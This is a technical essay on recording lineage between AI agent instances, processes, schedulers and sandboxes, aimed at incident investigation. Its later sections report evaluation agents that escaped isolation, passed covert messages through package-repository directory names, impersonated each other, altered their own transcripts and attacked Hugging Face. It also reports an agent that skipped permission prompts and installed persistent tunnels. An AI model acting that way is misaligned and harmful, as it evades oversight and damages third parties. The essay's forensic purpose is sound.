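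Wang and Zheng built the file part, BranchFS, and measured it on a laptop-class processor. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds with 100 files and 310 microseconds with 10,000. Committing a one-kilobyte change took 317 microseconds, and a one-megabyte change took 2.1 milliseconds. BranchFS read a large file at 19 percent of the normal speed in its ordinary mode and 82 percent in a mode that bypasses BranchFS for unmodified files. These delays are short compared with a typical model response, so the time needed to create branches is unlikely to stop a harness from using many of them.

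The process part is a system call, `branch()`, that Wang and Zheng have proposed but not yet implemented. It would return 0 to the parent and 1, 2, 3 and so on to the children, so each child would get its own number. `fork` does the opposite and returns 0 to the child.

A winning branch may take over its parent's PID, so that the parent appears to be one continuous process to the program waiting for it. This could obscure the lineage. Suppose process 5000 creates branches 5001, 5002 and 5003, and 5002 wins. Later events would carry PID 5000 even though they came from the process that started as 5002, so a recorder would have to log the takeover explicitly.

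The other problem is that an abort doesn't undo network activity. If 5003 uploads a file and then aborts, the file stays uploaded, but BranchFS discards the local changes that might have explained the upload. A recorder should therefore save the history of the losing branches as well as the winning one.

BranchFS can't yet combine changes from several branches. Agents often do something similar with text, when a parent agent reads several subagents' reports and writes one answer.

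### Why a shared cache doesn't prove shared ancestry

Model providers have their own version of copy-on-write. As a model processes a context, it calculates intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, which depend only on the text up to that point. *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, by finisky, explains that when two requests begin with exactly the same text, the server can reuse the results for that shared prefix. A parent and its context forks can share a long prefix and differ only in what follows it.

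The main difference from copy-on-write is that changing one token near the beginning of a context forces the server to recalculate everything after it, whereas a process that changes one page of memory needs a new copy of only that page. Suppose A's context has 100,000 tokens and the harness removes a password at token 40,000 before starting C. The server can reuse the results for the first 40,000 tokens but has to process the remaining 60,000 again.

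Anthropic notes that a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when both need the same context, because the fork's first request reuses the parent's cache. This saving gives developers a financial reason to copy everything, the default that Baumann and colleagues criticise.

A cache match isn't reliable evidence that one agent came from another, because the server compares text and doesn't check where the text came from.

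| Case | Did one copy the other's context? | Cache match |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated sessions with the same system prompt and project files | No | Possible for the shared beginning |
| A fork on the same model, soon after the copy | Yes | Likely |
| A branch that starts after the cache has expired | Yes | No |
| A branch that switches to another model | Yes | Normally none, because each model has its own cache |

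Ordinary memory has the same ambiguity. Baumann and colleagues point out that modern operating systems merge identical pages, so two processes can share physical memory even if neither came from the other.

A very long match between two agents' contexts is more informative if it extends past the system prompt and project files into the conversation, because unrelated agents are unlikely to produce the same text there independently. But the match still doesn't show which agent came first, or whether both copied a third, so the harness has to record each copy when it makes one.

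### How does a forked agent know that it is the copy?

A forked process can check the return value of `fork` to determine whether it is the parent or the child, but a forked agent has only its context. If agent C starts with an exact copy of agent A's context, nothing in that text identifies C as the copy unless the harness adds something.

Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design*, written for the coding agent Qwen Code, shows one way to tell a forked agent its role. Each fork receives the same history, then placeholder results and its own task, such as "Research A". The new text comes at the end, so it leaves the shared prefix unchanged. This text is a weaker signal than the return value of `fork()`, because a model may misread it and a later compaction may drop it.

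Without a clear signal, C might continue A's plan instead of its own task. If A's last message said that it would update the database next, both agents could update it. The copied history can also mislead an investigator. Suppose A deleted a file at message 12 and C's context includes a copy of messages 1 to 30. If someone asks C whether it deleted the file, it may well answer yes. A search of both transcripts could also count the deletion twice. The record should mark where C's copied history ends and its own actions begin.

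### Results that return to a parent

A parent process that waits for its child receives an exit status, which is a small number. The child has to send anything more through a channel such as a file or a pipe. A subagent's final report, by contrast, goes straight into another agent's context, where it can affect everything that agent does next.

Anthropic treats the report a child agent returns to its parent as a possible route for planted instructions. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates its own system messages, and adds a header to explain that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. The scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious, so a misleading but ordinary-looking claim can still reach the parent.

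A subagent's result doesn't always go to the agent that started it. In an interactive session, if one subagent resumes another that has finished, the resumed agent reports to the one that resumed it. In some non-interactive configurations, a nested subagent can outlast the agent that started it and then report to the main conversation. An investigator who traced only which agent started which would miss where the results went in both cases.

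An agent's context may also come from several other agents, whereas a process has only one parent at a time. For example, an agent may use reports from three subagents to write a brief for a fourth, and separate Claude Code sessions can pass findings and decisions to one another.

### Four kinds of edge

These cases need at least four types of edge between instances.

| Edge | What it identifies | What to save with it |
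|---|---|---|
| Started by | The instance or person whose action started the new one | The time |
| Context copied from | The instance whose history the new one began with | The last message copied, and any changes to the copy |
| Briefed by | The instance or person who wrote its task | The full text |
| Result returned to | The instance whose context received its output | The text and the point where it arrived |

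Suppose A writes B's brief at message 20 and branches C after message 30, while B is still working. B's report reaches A as message 34, and C's as message 38. Each line below reads from left to right:

```
B ── started by ───────────▶ A
B ── briefed by ───────────▶ A   (message 20)

C ── started by ───────────▶ A
C ── context copied from ──▶ A   (messages 1 to 30)
C ── briefed by ───────────▶ A   (task added after the copy)

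B ── result returned to ───▶ A   (message 34)
C ── result returned to ───▶ A   (message 38)
```

In the first three types, influence runs against the arrow, from A to B or C, but in the last type it runs along the arrow, back to A. A tracing tool has to handle the two directions differently.

The message numbers matter as much as the arrows because they show what C inherited from A. C copied A's context before B's report arrived, so the copy didn't include the report. If A had branched C after message 34, C would have started with B's whole report, even though no arrow joins B and C directly. A reader could then trace the report from C to A's history, and from there to B.

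Separate edges also distinguish relationships that a single "parent" field would mix up. When a user branches a saved session, the new session's "started by" edge points to the user and its "context copied from" edge points to the old session. If agent A later sends agent B a correction, B gets a second "briefed by" edge with a later time but keeps its single "started by" edge.

Findings that one session sends another while still working fit the fourth type if "result" includes partial results. A shared memory store is better recorded as its own object, with an edge for each write and read. Otherwise, the record would have to connect every agent that wrote to the store to every agent that later opened it, even when the second agent never read what the first wrote.

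## What happens to lineage when the parent exits or a service does the starting?

When agent A starts agent B directly, one "started by" edge is enough to record it. Agent E's start is harder to record because agent D arranged it but ended before a scheduler created E's process. Ordinary processes lose their ancestry in similar ways when a parent exits before its child or a service creates a process that another program requested.

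### How an orphaned process gets a new parent

When a parent exits before its child, the Linux kernel gives the child a new parent. This is reparenting. In the Linux kernel's *prctl* patch, Poettering and Kay Sievers give the order in which the kernel looks for a replacement:

1. another thread of the exiting process
2. the nearest ancestor that has declared itself a subreaper
3. the init process, PID 1

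A subreaper adopts its orphaned descendants. Poettering and Sievers added the option to be a subreaper for service managers, which need to know when the services they started have ended.

Suppose the user's service manager, process 1500, is a subreaper and harness 4100 runs beneath it. The harness starts shell 620, which starts program 621 in the background.

| Time | Event | Parent of 621 in the process table |
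|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Shell 620 creates 621 | 620 |
| 10:00:01 | Shell 620 exits | 1500 |
| 18:00:00 | Process 1500 exits | 1 |

Shell 620 has no other threads, so the kernel searches its ancestors. Process 4100 is still running but isn't a subreaper, so the kernel skips it and makes 1500 the new parent. If program 621 then looks up its parent's PID, it gets 1500, according to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* (2024).

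A monitor that recorded the creation of 621 would list 620 as the parent, because 620 created it. A monitor that read the process table at noon would list 1500, the process that will collect 621's exit status. Both records are correct, but a log that uses "parent" for both relationships is ambiguous.

Subreapers can preserve some ancestry. Poettering and Sievers compare process listings with and without them. Without them, services such as `polkitd` and `upowerd` appear unrelated to any other process. With them, the services appear beneath `dbus-daemon`, which started them. If a harness declared itself a subreaper, program 621 would move to 4100, keeping its link to the harness but losing its link to shell 620. Child processes don't inherit the setting, so a subagent's harness running as a separate process would also have to declare itself a subreaper. Subreapers can also mislead a monitor.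 Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Agent-Warden's exit-time links may point to a subreaper instead of the process that spawned the child.

Windows doesn't assign a new parent when the original exits. Microsoft's *Not even getting to the airtight hatchway* explains that Windows uses the parent's identity only while creating the child, for example to decide which open handles the child inherits. The child's entry keeps the parent's PID, even if an unrelated process later reuses that PID.

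### Services that detach on purpose

Many background services, or daemons, deliberately leave the process that started them. systemd's *daemon(7)* describes the traditional procedure. Suppose that a shell runs a server program as process 700:

1. Process 700 creates 701.
2. Process 701 calls `setsid`, which moves it to a new session with no terminal.
3. Process 701 creates 702, which will be the actual service.
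4. Process 701 exits, so 702 gets a new parent, normally PID 1.
5. Process 702 reports that it is ready, and 700 exits.

The second process creation ensures that the service can never acquire a terminal again. A recorder must capture both creations to rebuild the chain 700 → 701 → 702. Since services routinely detach this way, having PID 1 as a parent isn't suspicious in itself, although attackers can break a process tree deliberately.

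The same procedure also removes or resets environment variables that might cause problems. If a harness stored agent C's identifier in one of these variables, the service might discard it while detaching.

### When the service is the creator

systemd's documentation recommends a different method for modern services. The program doesn't detach, because systemd starts it as a service in the first place. In that case no reparenting occurs, and even a perfect record of process creation has systemd as the parent.

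A process's creator is what started it, and its requester is the party on whose behalf it was started. When a shell runs a command, the shell is usually both. When an intermediary such as a service starts the process, the creator and requester differ, and a record with only a parent field omits the requester.

| Intermediary | Usual parent of the new process | Where to look for the requester |
|---|---|---|
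| cron | A cron process | The user's job file and whatever wrote it |
| systemd | The system or user service manager | The service's settings and the event that triggered it |
| Windows Task Scheduler | The service process that hosts it | The task definition and the task log |
| Windows Management Instrumentation | Its provider process | The log of management requests |
| macOS launchd | launchd | The job's settings file and whatever wrote it |
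| Container daemon | A helper process of the container software | The request sent to the daemon |

One service can have several triggers. In systemd's example, a print server might start when traffic arrives at its network port, when someone plugs in a printer, or when a file appears in the print queue. The process tree would look the same each time, so an investigator also needs to know which trigger fired and, for the network port or the queue, which program sent the data.

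Windows records both a new process's parent and the thread that created it, in separate fields of Microsoft's *PS_CREATE_NOTIFY_INFO structure (ntddk.h)*. Scorpio Software's *Parent Process vs. Creator Process* (2021) explains that this thread belongs to the real creator. The thread usually belongs to the parent too, but a program can specify a different parent. For instance, when a user approves an administrator prompt, a Windows service creates the new process and sets the process that requested it as the parent. For a scheduled task, both fields normally lead to the scheduler's process, so neither identifies who or what scheduled the task.

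On macOS, the problem affects even ordinary applications. Bradley's incident response talk, *Grafting Apple Tree's*, shows a standard process tree in which Chrome, Calculator, Calendar and Terminal are all children of launchd. In *macOS Sensor Wrongly Identifying Parent Process*, Broadcom acknowledged in 2024 that its Carbon Black software gave an incorrect or unknown parent for some processes that launchd had started, including Chrome.

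macOS can treat one process as responsible for another, for example when a helper program requests access to private files. Bradley uses this relationship to help build a more useful tree, since it can connect a helper to its application. But the responsible process isn't necessarily the one that requested the launch, and a job that launchd starts next week may well be its own responsible process.

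### Which records survive?

The simplest remedy is to record the parent at creation and never overwrite it. If a later parent matters, it belongs in a separate field. Apple's *es_process_t*, the process description that macOS gives to security software, has one field for the parent's PID and another for the original parent's.

That record may cover only one generation. Current guidance for the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format for security events, is to give full details of only the immediate parent (Wasson, 2025). A separate field can list earlier ancestors. This keeps events short, but an investigator often depends on older events for the rest of the ancestry, and some of those may be missing.

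Another remedy is to give a process a mark that its children inherit. Linux's audit system has two such marks, a login ID for the user who originally logged in and a session ID. *Linux Audit Framework question* (Grubb, 2012) describes the login ID as inherited, so it can still identify a user who has switched to the administrator account. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each new login automatically gets the next session ID. Once a login ID is set, changing it requires a special privilege, and an administrator can forbid changes altogether.

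Suppose a developer logs in and gets session 57, then starts harness 4100. Every shell the harness starts belongs to session 57, as does any service that detaches from one of those shells. An investigator who finds an orphan under PID 1 can therefore connect it to the developer's login.

The session ID doesn't carry over to jobs started by cron. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid(8)* (2023) lists cron's daemon alongside remote login as a place where the system should set the login ID. A job that agent D schedules would therefore start with the account's usual login ID but a new session ID, say 91, with no link to session 57. Even within one session, the ID doesn't distinguish agents A, B and C from each other or from anything the developer types in the same login.

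The auid also depends on correct configuration. The user who wrote to Grubb found 4294967295, the value for "not set", in every record he checked. In *auid field when switching user*, another user saw the ID change to the administrator's after switching accounts, though it is supposed to stay the same. The replies in both cases suggested that a login program lacked the necessary setting.

Control groups are sets of processes that Linux can label and manage together. According to Ubuntu's documentation, systemd puts each service in its own group, and Red Hat's *Relationships Between Subsystems, Hierarchies, Control Groups and Tasks* explains that a new process joins its parent's groups. A process keeps its groups when it is reparented. In LWN's *systemd for Administrators, Part II*, Poettering says that an unprivileged process can't leave its group, however often it forks or renames itself.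 This restriction is looser on newer systems, where an administrator can let an ordinary user manage part of the group hierarchy.

If each harness ran in its own control group, an administrator could find and stop every process descended from the harness through ordinary process creation. The group wouldn't show which process had started which, and it wouldn't include a job that a scheduler runs later.

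| Record | After the parent exits | After a service detaches | When cron starts a job later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current parent | Changes | Changes | A cron process |
| Parent at creation | Stays | Stays | A cron process |
| Audit session ID | Stays | Stays | New |
| Control group | Stays | Stays | Normally not the requester's |
| Agent ID in the environment | Stays | May disappear | Absent unless the job sets it |

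### Joining the job log to the process log

The service that runs a scheduled job usually records who requested it. cron typically logs the user, the command and a PID for each run. An investigator can match the PID and time to the kernel's record of the process, look up the job in the user's job file, and then find the process that wrote the file.

The last step can fail because a user's cron jobs normally share one file, and the editing command installs a new copy of the whole file. Suppose D adds a job on Monday, a backup program adds a different one on Tuesday, and D's job starts E on Wednesday. The backup program wrote the file last, so an investigator needs Monday's version to see that D added the job. Marks that travel through files don't solve this either, because under Agent-Warden's rules cron would become marked when it read the file, and so would every job it started afterwards.

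Services also delete old logs. If a machine keeps its process log for 90 days and D's job runs every night for a year, the record that D created the job will be gone for about three-quarters of the runs.

### Elastic's case from July 2026

Elastic published a case study of activity on one developer's Mac that included Claude Code, a public tunnel and jobs that launchd starts at login. Elastic sells the software that collected the evidence, and the case study had no outside check.

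Two searches led the analysts to the Mac. One started from a domain with a poor reputation on VirusTotal, which collects malware verdicts. A process descended from Claude Code had contacted that domain. The other started from related behaviour alerts, including one for an AI tool installing something persistent. Using both, the analysts reconstructed a sequence of process, file and network events from 23 July 2026.

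Claude Code was running with an option that skips permission prompts. A shell below it in the process tree repeatedly requested a login page at a public tunnel address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and fetched a summary of spending. The session also used `cloudflared` to make a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. It installed several launchd jobs to keep the tunnels and related programs running, along with a watchdog set to run every 60 seconds.

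Process ancestry was essential because shells and other helpers did much of the work, and their descent from Claude Code connected them. The launchd jobs weaken this connection. Elastic's software first detected ngrok, another tunnel program, under a shell, and later also under launchd. One of the jobs was for ngrok, so launchd probably started the later copy. But if a shell had started ngrok and then exited, launchd would have adopted the orphan, and the current parent would also be launchd. Apple's field for the original parent could distinguish these cases, because it would contain launchd's PID if launchd started ngrok and the shell's PID if the shell did.

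Other parts of the sequence are also uncertain. The software hadn't captured the arguments to `cloudflared`, so Elastic reconstructed a typical command and left the port number blank. Two days earlier, the ordinary utility `cat` had written to Claude's project memory. Elastic suggests that the agent may have been updating its own notes, but the write could have happened hours before or after the other activity.

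The largest uncertainty is who asked for the tunnel. The developer may have been using the agent to manage a private dashboard remotely, or the sequence may have been something more serious. Elastic leaves both possibilities open, which seems right to me because the evidence supports Claude Code as the ancestor of the processes but doesn't show who wanted the tunnel. The conversation transcript could have shown whether the user asked for it, but Elastic doesn't report using one.

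A rule based on launchd as the parent would not have settled it either. Elastic's *Suspicious Hidden Child Process of Launchd* raises an alert when launchd starts a program whose name begins with a dot, a common way to hide a file. The rule can find a suspicious login job, but someone still has to work out who installed it.

### Agents that start from queues, timers and webhooks

Organisations can start agents through the same kinds of intermediary. One example is a webhook, a web request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a customer opening a support ticket.

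| What triggers the agent | Creator | Requester | Link to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | The worker that takes a message | Whoever put the message there | Message ID and sender |
| Timer | The scheduler | Whoever set up the job | Job version and its author |
| Webhook | The service that receives it | The person or program whose action caused it | Delivery ID and original event |
| Build system | The build worker | Whoever submitted the change | Change ID and build settings |

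An agent can have more than one requester. Suppose an engineer configures a build system to start a review agent for every code change, and agent B submits a change under a developer's account. The engineer set up the reviews and B triggered this one, but the build system may record only the developer. An investigation of one strange review should probably start with B's change, but if every review is wrong, the engineer's settings are a better place to start. The record should therefore identify both the engineer and B, and save B's instance identifier separately from the account it used.

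Many queues deliver a message again if the first worker crashes, so one request can produce two agents. Both start records should contain the same message ID. If a worker combines ten messages into a single agent's brief, the start record should list all ten IDs.

### Which records must carry D's identifier?

Suppose D has the instance identifier `d71` and, at 16:20, creates a job that will start an agent at 02:00 each night. D ends at 16:40. At 17:10, the developer changes the start time to 03:00, and the next morning the scheduler starts E at the new time.

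The links needed to trace E back to D, and from D to B, are:

1. **D's start record** contains `d71` and identifies B as the agent that started it.
2. **The first version of the job** contains `d71` as its author and the full brief that D wrote.
3. **The second version** identifies the developer as the person who changed the time, and keeps a link to the first.
4. **The scheduler's run record** connects the second version of the job to E's process.
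5. **E's start record** contains E's own identifier, the scheduler as creator, `d71` as requester and the job version.

The first, second and fifth of these records must include D's identifier. The run record can include the job version instead, as long as someone keeps the job's history. Copying `d71` into E's start record is partly a precaution in case that history is lost first.

The job's version history also prevents two mistakes. If the developer's edit replaced D as the job's recorded author, an investigator would examine the developer's actions and miss the agent that wrote the brief. If the system kept only the original author, the investigator could blame D for a brief that someone else had completely rewritten.

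E won't inherit an environment variable containing `d71` from D, because systemd starts services with a cleaned environment. The job definition has to set the variable. The variable needs a different name, such as `REQUESTED_BY`, from the one that holds the current agent's identifier. Otherwise, every shell that E starts would appear to belong to D.

| Missing link | What an investigator could still conclude |
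|---|---|
| D's start record | D requested E, but D's connection to B is unknown |
| `d71` in both the job history and E's start record | The job led to E, but its author is unknown |
| Job version in both the run record and E's start record | D requested E, but which version of the brief E received is uncertain |
| E's start record | The job started a process, but which agent ran there is uncertain |

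Recording the requester in each job definition is also useful before the job runs. Suppose an administrator wants to stop B and everything it set in motion at 18:00. The process tree doesn't include E, which doesn't exist yet, but a search of the scheduled jobs for the identifiers of B and its descendants would find D's job nine hours before it runs.

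## Can lineage be followed across containers and sandboxes?

When B starts D in a new container, logs from the host and from inside the container can record different PIDs, parents and file paths for D's process. An investigator can match the two sets of entries only with a record identifying each container, and many containers exist for just a few minutes.

### One process, two PIDs

A namespace is a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of some resource, such as PIDs, mounted files or network addresses. A container normally has several. PID namespaces nest, and a process has one PID in its own namespace and another in each namespace above it.

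| | On the host | Inside D's container |
|---|---|---|
| D's harness process | 7312 | 1 |
| Its parent | 7290, a helper of the container service | 0 |
| A shell that D starts | 7340 | 8 |
| D's notes | `/containers/d/work/notes.txt` | `/work/notes.txt` |

The kernel gives the parent as 0 because process 7290 has no number in the container's namespace. A recorder inside the container therefore can't identify what started D. Linux lists all of a process's PIDs in its `/proc` entry, but that entry disappears when the process ends.

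Identifying files by path or connections by address can make a recorder report false influences or miss real ones. If fifty containers each have their own `/work/notes.txt`, a recorder that identifies files by path treats them as one file, so an agent that wrote to it in one container appears to have influenced every agent that read it in the others. If D's container shares a folder with the host, the same file has two paths, and the recorder may miss a real influence. The address 127.0.0.1 is local to each container that has its own network namespace, so a connection within one container can look like a connection within another.

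### False and missing edges

*CLARION* (Chen, Irshad and colleagues, 2021) examines these errors and presents a provenance recorder for containerized services. One error occurs because Linux audit mixes two PID numberings when a process creates another. It records the creator's PID as the host numbers it, but takes the child's PID from the system call's return value, which uses the creator's namespace.

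If D's harness starts a shell, the record in effect lists 7312 as the creator of process 8, but the shell's later activity appears under 7340. A recorder that treats both numbers as host process IDs links 7312 to the host's unrelated process 8 and leaves 7340 without a parent. If the harness is still running, the recorder can repair the link using the current parent listed in the shell's own records.

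CLARION records each process's namespaces when the process starts or its namespaces change, converts PIDs to the host's numbering, and adds a namespace to names that would otherwise be ambiguous. It also detects the sequence of system calls that container software uses to set up a container, so the graph shows where each container begins. For attacks against containers, existing recorders produced fragmented graphs, while CLARION produced connected ones. The method requires a host kernel that handles the container's system calls, and not every sandbox uses one.

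*ALASTOR* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) covers serverless functions, small programs that a cloud platform runs on request in containers it creates and removes. To save start-up time, a platform often keeps a container "warm" and reuses it for the next request. An attacker can leave a file there during one request and use it during another, and a log that follows each request separately has no edge linking the two requests.

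ALASTOR records each function's system calls and the requests it receives and sends, then combines the records from all functions in a central graph. Datta and colleagues built it for the OpenFaaS platform and measured an overhead of 13.74 percent on a sample retail application. That overhead is noticeable for functions that may run for a fraction of a second, but the same recorder would probably delay agents less because they spend so much time waiting for a model.

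An agent platform that reuses sandboxes has the same problem. If D ends and the platform gives D's warm container to an unrelated agent, a file that D left behind could influence the new agent. The sandbox's record should list both agents and when the second replaced the first.

### The missing container number

On Linux, container software builds a container from namespaces and control groups. The kernel has no container object and keeps no single container identifier that an audit record could include.

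In 2017, Richard Guy Briggs of Red Hat proposed adding a container ID to the Linux kernel's audit records. Container software would assign the ID to a container's first process, and that process's descendants would inherit it. The scheme resembles the login ID that audit already uses, and only a privileged program could set the container ID. It was harder to apply to nested containers and to containers that share a network namespace, because a network event may then belong to more than one container. The proposal had gone through at least ten versions by early 2021, but the standard kernel still had no such ID in 2025.

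Monitoring tools therefore infer the container from other evidence, usually the name of its control group, which often includes an identifier chosen by the container software. Namespaces also have numbers, but the kernel has traditionally been free to reuse a number after its namespace ends, so a record needs both the number and a time to identify the namespace.

### What the host can see

Containers are only one way to confine an agent, and stronger isolation often gives the host less to record.

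| Sandbox | What the host can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Each process, file and connection | The container's identity, without a mapping |
| System-call filter | Each process, and the calls the filter allows | Calls the filter refuses |
| Sandbox with its own system-call handler, such as gVisor | The handler's processes and the calls they make to the host | Which program inside made a request |
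| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The virtual machine's process, disk use and network traffic | Processes and file names inside |

A system-call filter specifies which calls the kernel refuses. The programs it restricts are still ordinary host processes, so kernel hooks still work, but a refused call may leave no record unless the filter is set to log it.

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, so if D runs `cat notes.txt` inside one, the host may record only that the virtual machine's process read part of a disk image. To see the `cat` command, an investigator needs a recorder inside the virtual machine that sends its records out as it makes them. An agent that gains control of the virtual machine could interfere with that recorder, so the host's coarser record is worth keeping too.

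### Pairing the agent with its sandbox

The container service has an identifier for D's sandbox but may have none for D. B's harness has an identifier for D, `d71`, but doesn't learn the sandbox's until the service creates it. The launcher, whichever program asks for the sandbox on B's behalf, is the only place where both are certain to meet. It should record them in this order:

1. The launcher saves D's start record, with `d71` and B's identifier.
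2. It requests a sandbox and includes `d71` in the request.
3. The service replies with the sandbox's identifier, say `f3a9`, and the host where it runs.
4. The launcher saves the pair `d71` and `f3a9`, then lets D make its first model request.
5. When D ends or moves to another sandbox, the launcher records the time at which the pairing stopped.

Without this record, an investigator has to match agents to sandboxes by time. That may work if a harness starts one agent an hour, but if it starts thirty sandboxes in the same second, any of them could be D's, and D may have finished before anyone looks. A copy of `d71` inside the sandbox is convenient for labelling shells, but D might be able to change it, so the pair should be kept in a log outside the sandbox.

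With the pair saved, the host's record of process 7312 leads to `f3a9`, then to `d71`, then to B.

### Twelve hundred agents in separate sandboxes

An incident in July 2026 shows how much a record of this kind can still leave out. While OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents that it had meant to isolate from one another began to communicate, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

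This was an easy case for lineage in one respect. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, so the agents' commands didn't mix the way B's and C's do in process 4100. The launcher could have matched each agent to its sandbox.

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a service from which they could install software packages. They wrote messages as directory names, and other agents read them by listing the directories. BackTracker ignores directory listings, so it would have omitted the main channel these agents used to give one another work.

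An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board on 8 July. About ten hours later, a new agent introduced itself as PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a redaction). It had the same task as the first agent and more budget left, and the first agent sent it a file of notes. PHASEONE[big] then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work.

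Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents' trajectories, the records of their runs, and found that 9 had at some point received assignments downstream of PHASEONE[big]. A perfect spawn tree would have contained none of this:

```
Spawn tree                     Assignments

evaluation system              PHASEONE[big]
├── PHASEONE10841              └── agent X
├── PHASEONE[big]                  └── agent Y
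├── agent X
└── agent Y
```

X and Y stand for any two agents in such a chain. The left-hand tree correctly shows that the evaluation system started all four agents, but it shows them as siblings with no connection to each other. The right-hand tree has to come from messages. Of the four kinds of edge between instances, each agent has one "started by" edge to the evaluation system, and X and Y each later gain a "briefed by" edge to an agent that had no part in starting them.

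The result of 9 in 30 shows that such delegation was common, but it is a rough estimate, since a sample of that size is compatible with a true share of about 17 to 48 percent. The web version from Wijk and colleagues also has a figure whose title describes a tree for "30 randomly selected downstream agents", which seems to be a different sample.

### Names that the agents chose

The names on the board were poor evidence of lineage. Agents often based the names on their tasks, so two agents with similar names might have the same assignment without either having started the other. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. They had also been unsure whether each name belonged to one agent throughout, but concluded that it usually did after tracing messages back to the transcripts.

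On 13 July, an agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and set off an action on that agent's behalf. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of the day they had published keys under 19 names and signed 429 messages. The signatures tied messages to a key but not to a sandbox, because nothing outside the board confirmed the original claim to each name. At least once, an agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

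OpenAI's own credentials didn't distinguish the agents either. By design, many research workloads had shared one Artifactory credential, so a request made with it could have come from any of them. Agents used it to post on an earlier board in May. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, so the shared credential doesn't explain the uncertainty about names on the July board. The agent that started that board mentioned in its reasoning that it was browsing the service without logging in, which would identify the sender even less well.

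Suppose instead that the launcher had given each sandbox its own credential and saved it with the agent's identifier. Artifactory's log might then have contained entries like these invented ones:

| Time | Credential | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 10:21:04 | Sandbox 412 | Create a directory whose name assigns work to agent X |
| 10:23:40 | Sandbox 977 | List the main directory |
| 10:31:15 | Sandbox 977 | Create a directory whose name accepts the work |

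The log would identify the sandbox each message came from, whatever name the agent had chosen, and would give exact times. The credential would have made the accidental impersonation obvious.

It would be less informative about who had read what. By the evening of 9 July, a listing of the main directory was 14 megabytes, so an agent that requested it received thousands of messages at once. The second entry therefore shows only that sandbox 977 could have seen the assignment. Only the reply, or the agent's transcript, suggests that it took the work on. Some agents later set up personal mailboxes, and a request for one would be better evidence that an agent had read a particular message, because it returned far fewer messages.

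Separate credentials could also fail if agents shared them, as these agents did with credentials they had found elsewhere. The service could check that each credential comes from the sandbox it belongs to, but that wouldn't help with messages sent through other services, which Wijk and colleagues also found.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from 1.2 million entries copied from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To test how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93. For six others, it found only the likely agent or an agent whose script had probably sent the message.

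An earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much less useful for tracing messages to their authors. Of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, OpenAI could trace only 25 percent to an author in that set. The later, larger set came mostly from a search for transcripts that mentioned the message board. Searching for the board the agents shared was a better starting point than searching for signs of the damage.

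The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running the `date` command. When they hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Such estimates can order a week's events but are far too coarse for the sub-second matching that AgentSight does.

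Some activity was missing from the transcripts. When a container reset, the agent's memory and recent transcript reverted to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had found messages it had written but didn't remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, and that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 percent of activity on the board. A new instance identifier after each reset would at least have marked the gaps.

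Wijk and colleagues could not establish why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time around 01:30 on 12 July. An end record that gave a reason might have settled this. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts. Because most transcripts were extremely long, the investigators relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents made mistakes that took time to notice. Totals such as 700 attackers are based on that automated classification.

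Hugging Face had a different view of the same events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its later account, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs on an outside sandbox that the attackers had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The account refers to "the agent" as though there were only one. This is understandable because hundreds of agents were sharing tools and stolen credentials, and a log at the receiving end would record the credential but not which agent was using it.

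The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with a third party, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same third-party account. These matches linked the attack to OpenAI, but an investigator would still need OpenAI's transcripts to trace any of the 17,600 actions Hugging Face identified to a particular agent.

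OpenAI has since required its research workloads to run in small virtual machines and is adding sensors on the hosts. The virtual machines should isolate agents better, but a sensor on the host will detect less of what each agent does unless something inside the machine reports it. OpenAI is also building a tool to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. None of those categories would pick out PHASEONE[big] and all the agents working on its assignments, because the assignments crossed between tasks, so responders who wanted to stop that group would need a record of which agents had briefed which others.

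## Why does tracing back from one event implicate almost everything?

A complete record explains little if it connects an event to too many possible causes. In the July incident, a backward trace from any agent that had listed the message board's main directory would have to include thousands of messages. Security researchers call this dependency explosion and know it best from long-running processes.

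Suppose a server process handles 1,000 requests in turn, and for each one it reads one file and then writes another. The kernel records the reads and writes but not what the process did with the data in between, so every file already read is a possible source of each new output. The first output has one possible source, the second has two and the last has 1,000:

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = (1,000 × 1,001) / 2 = 500,500

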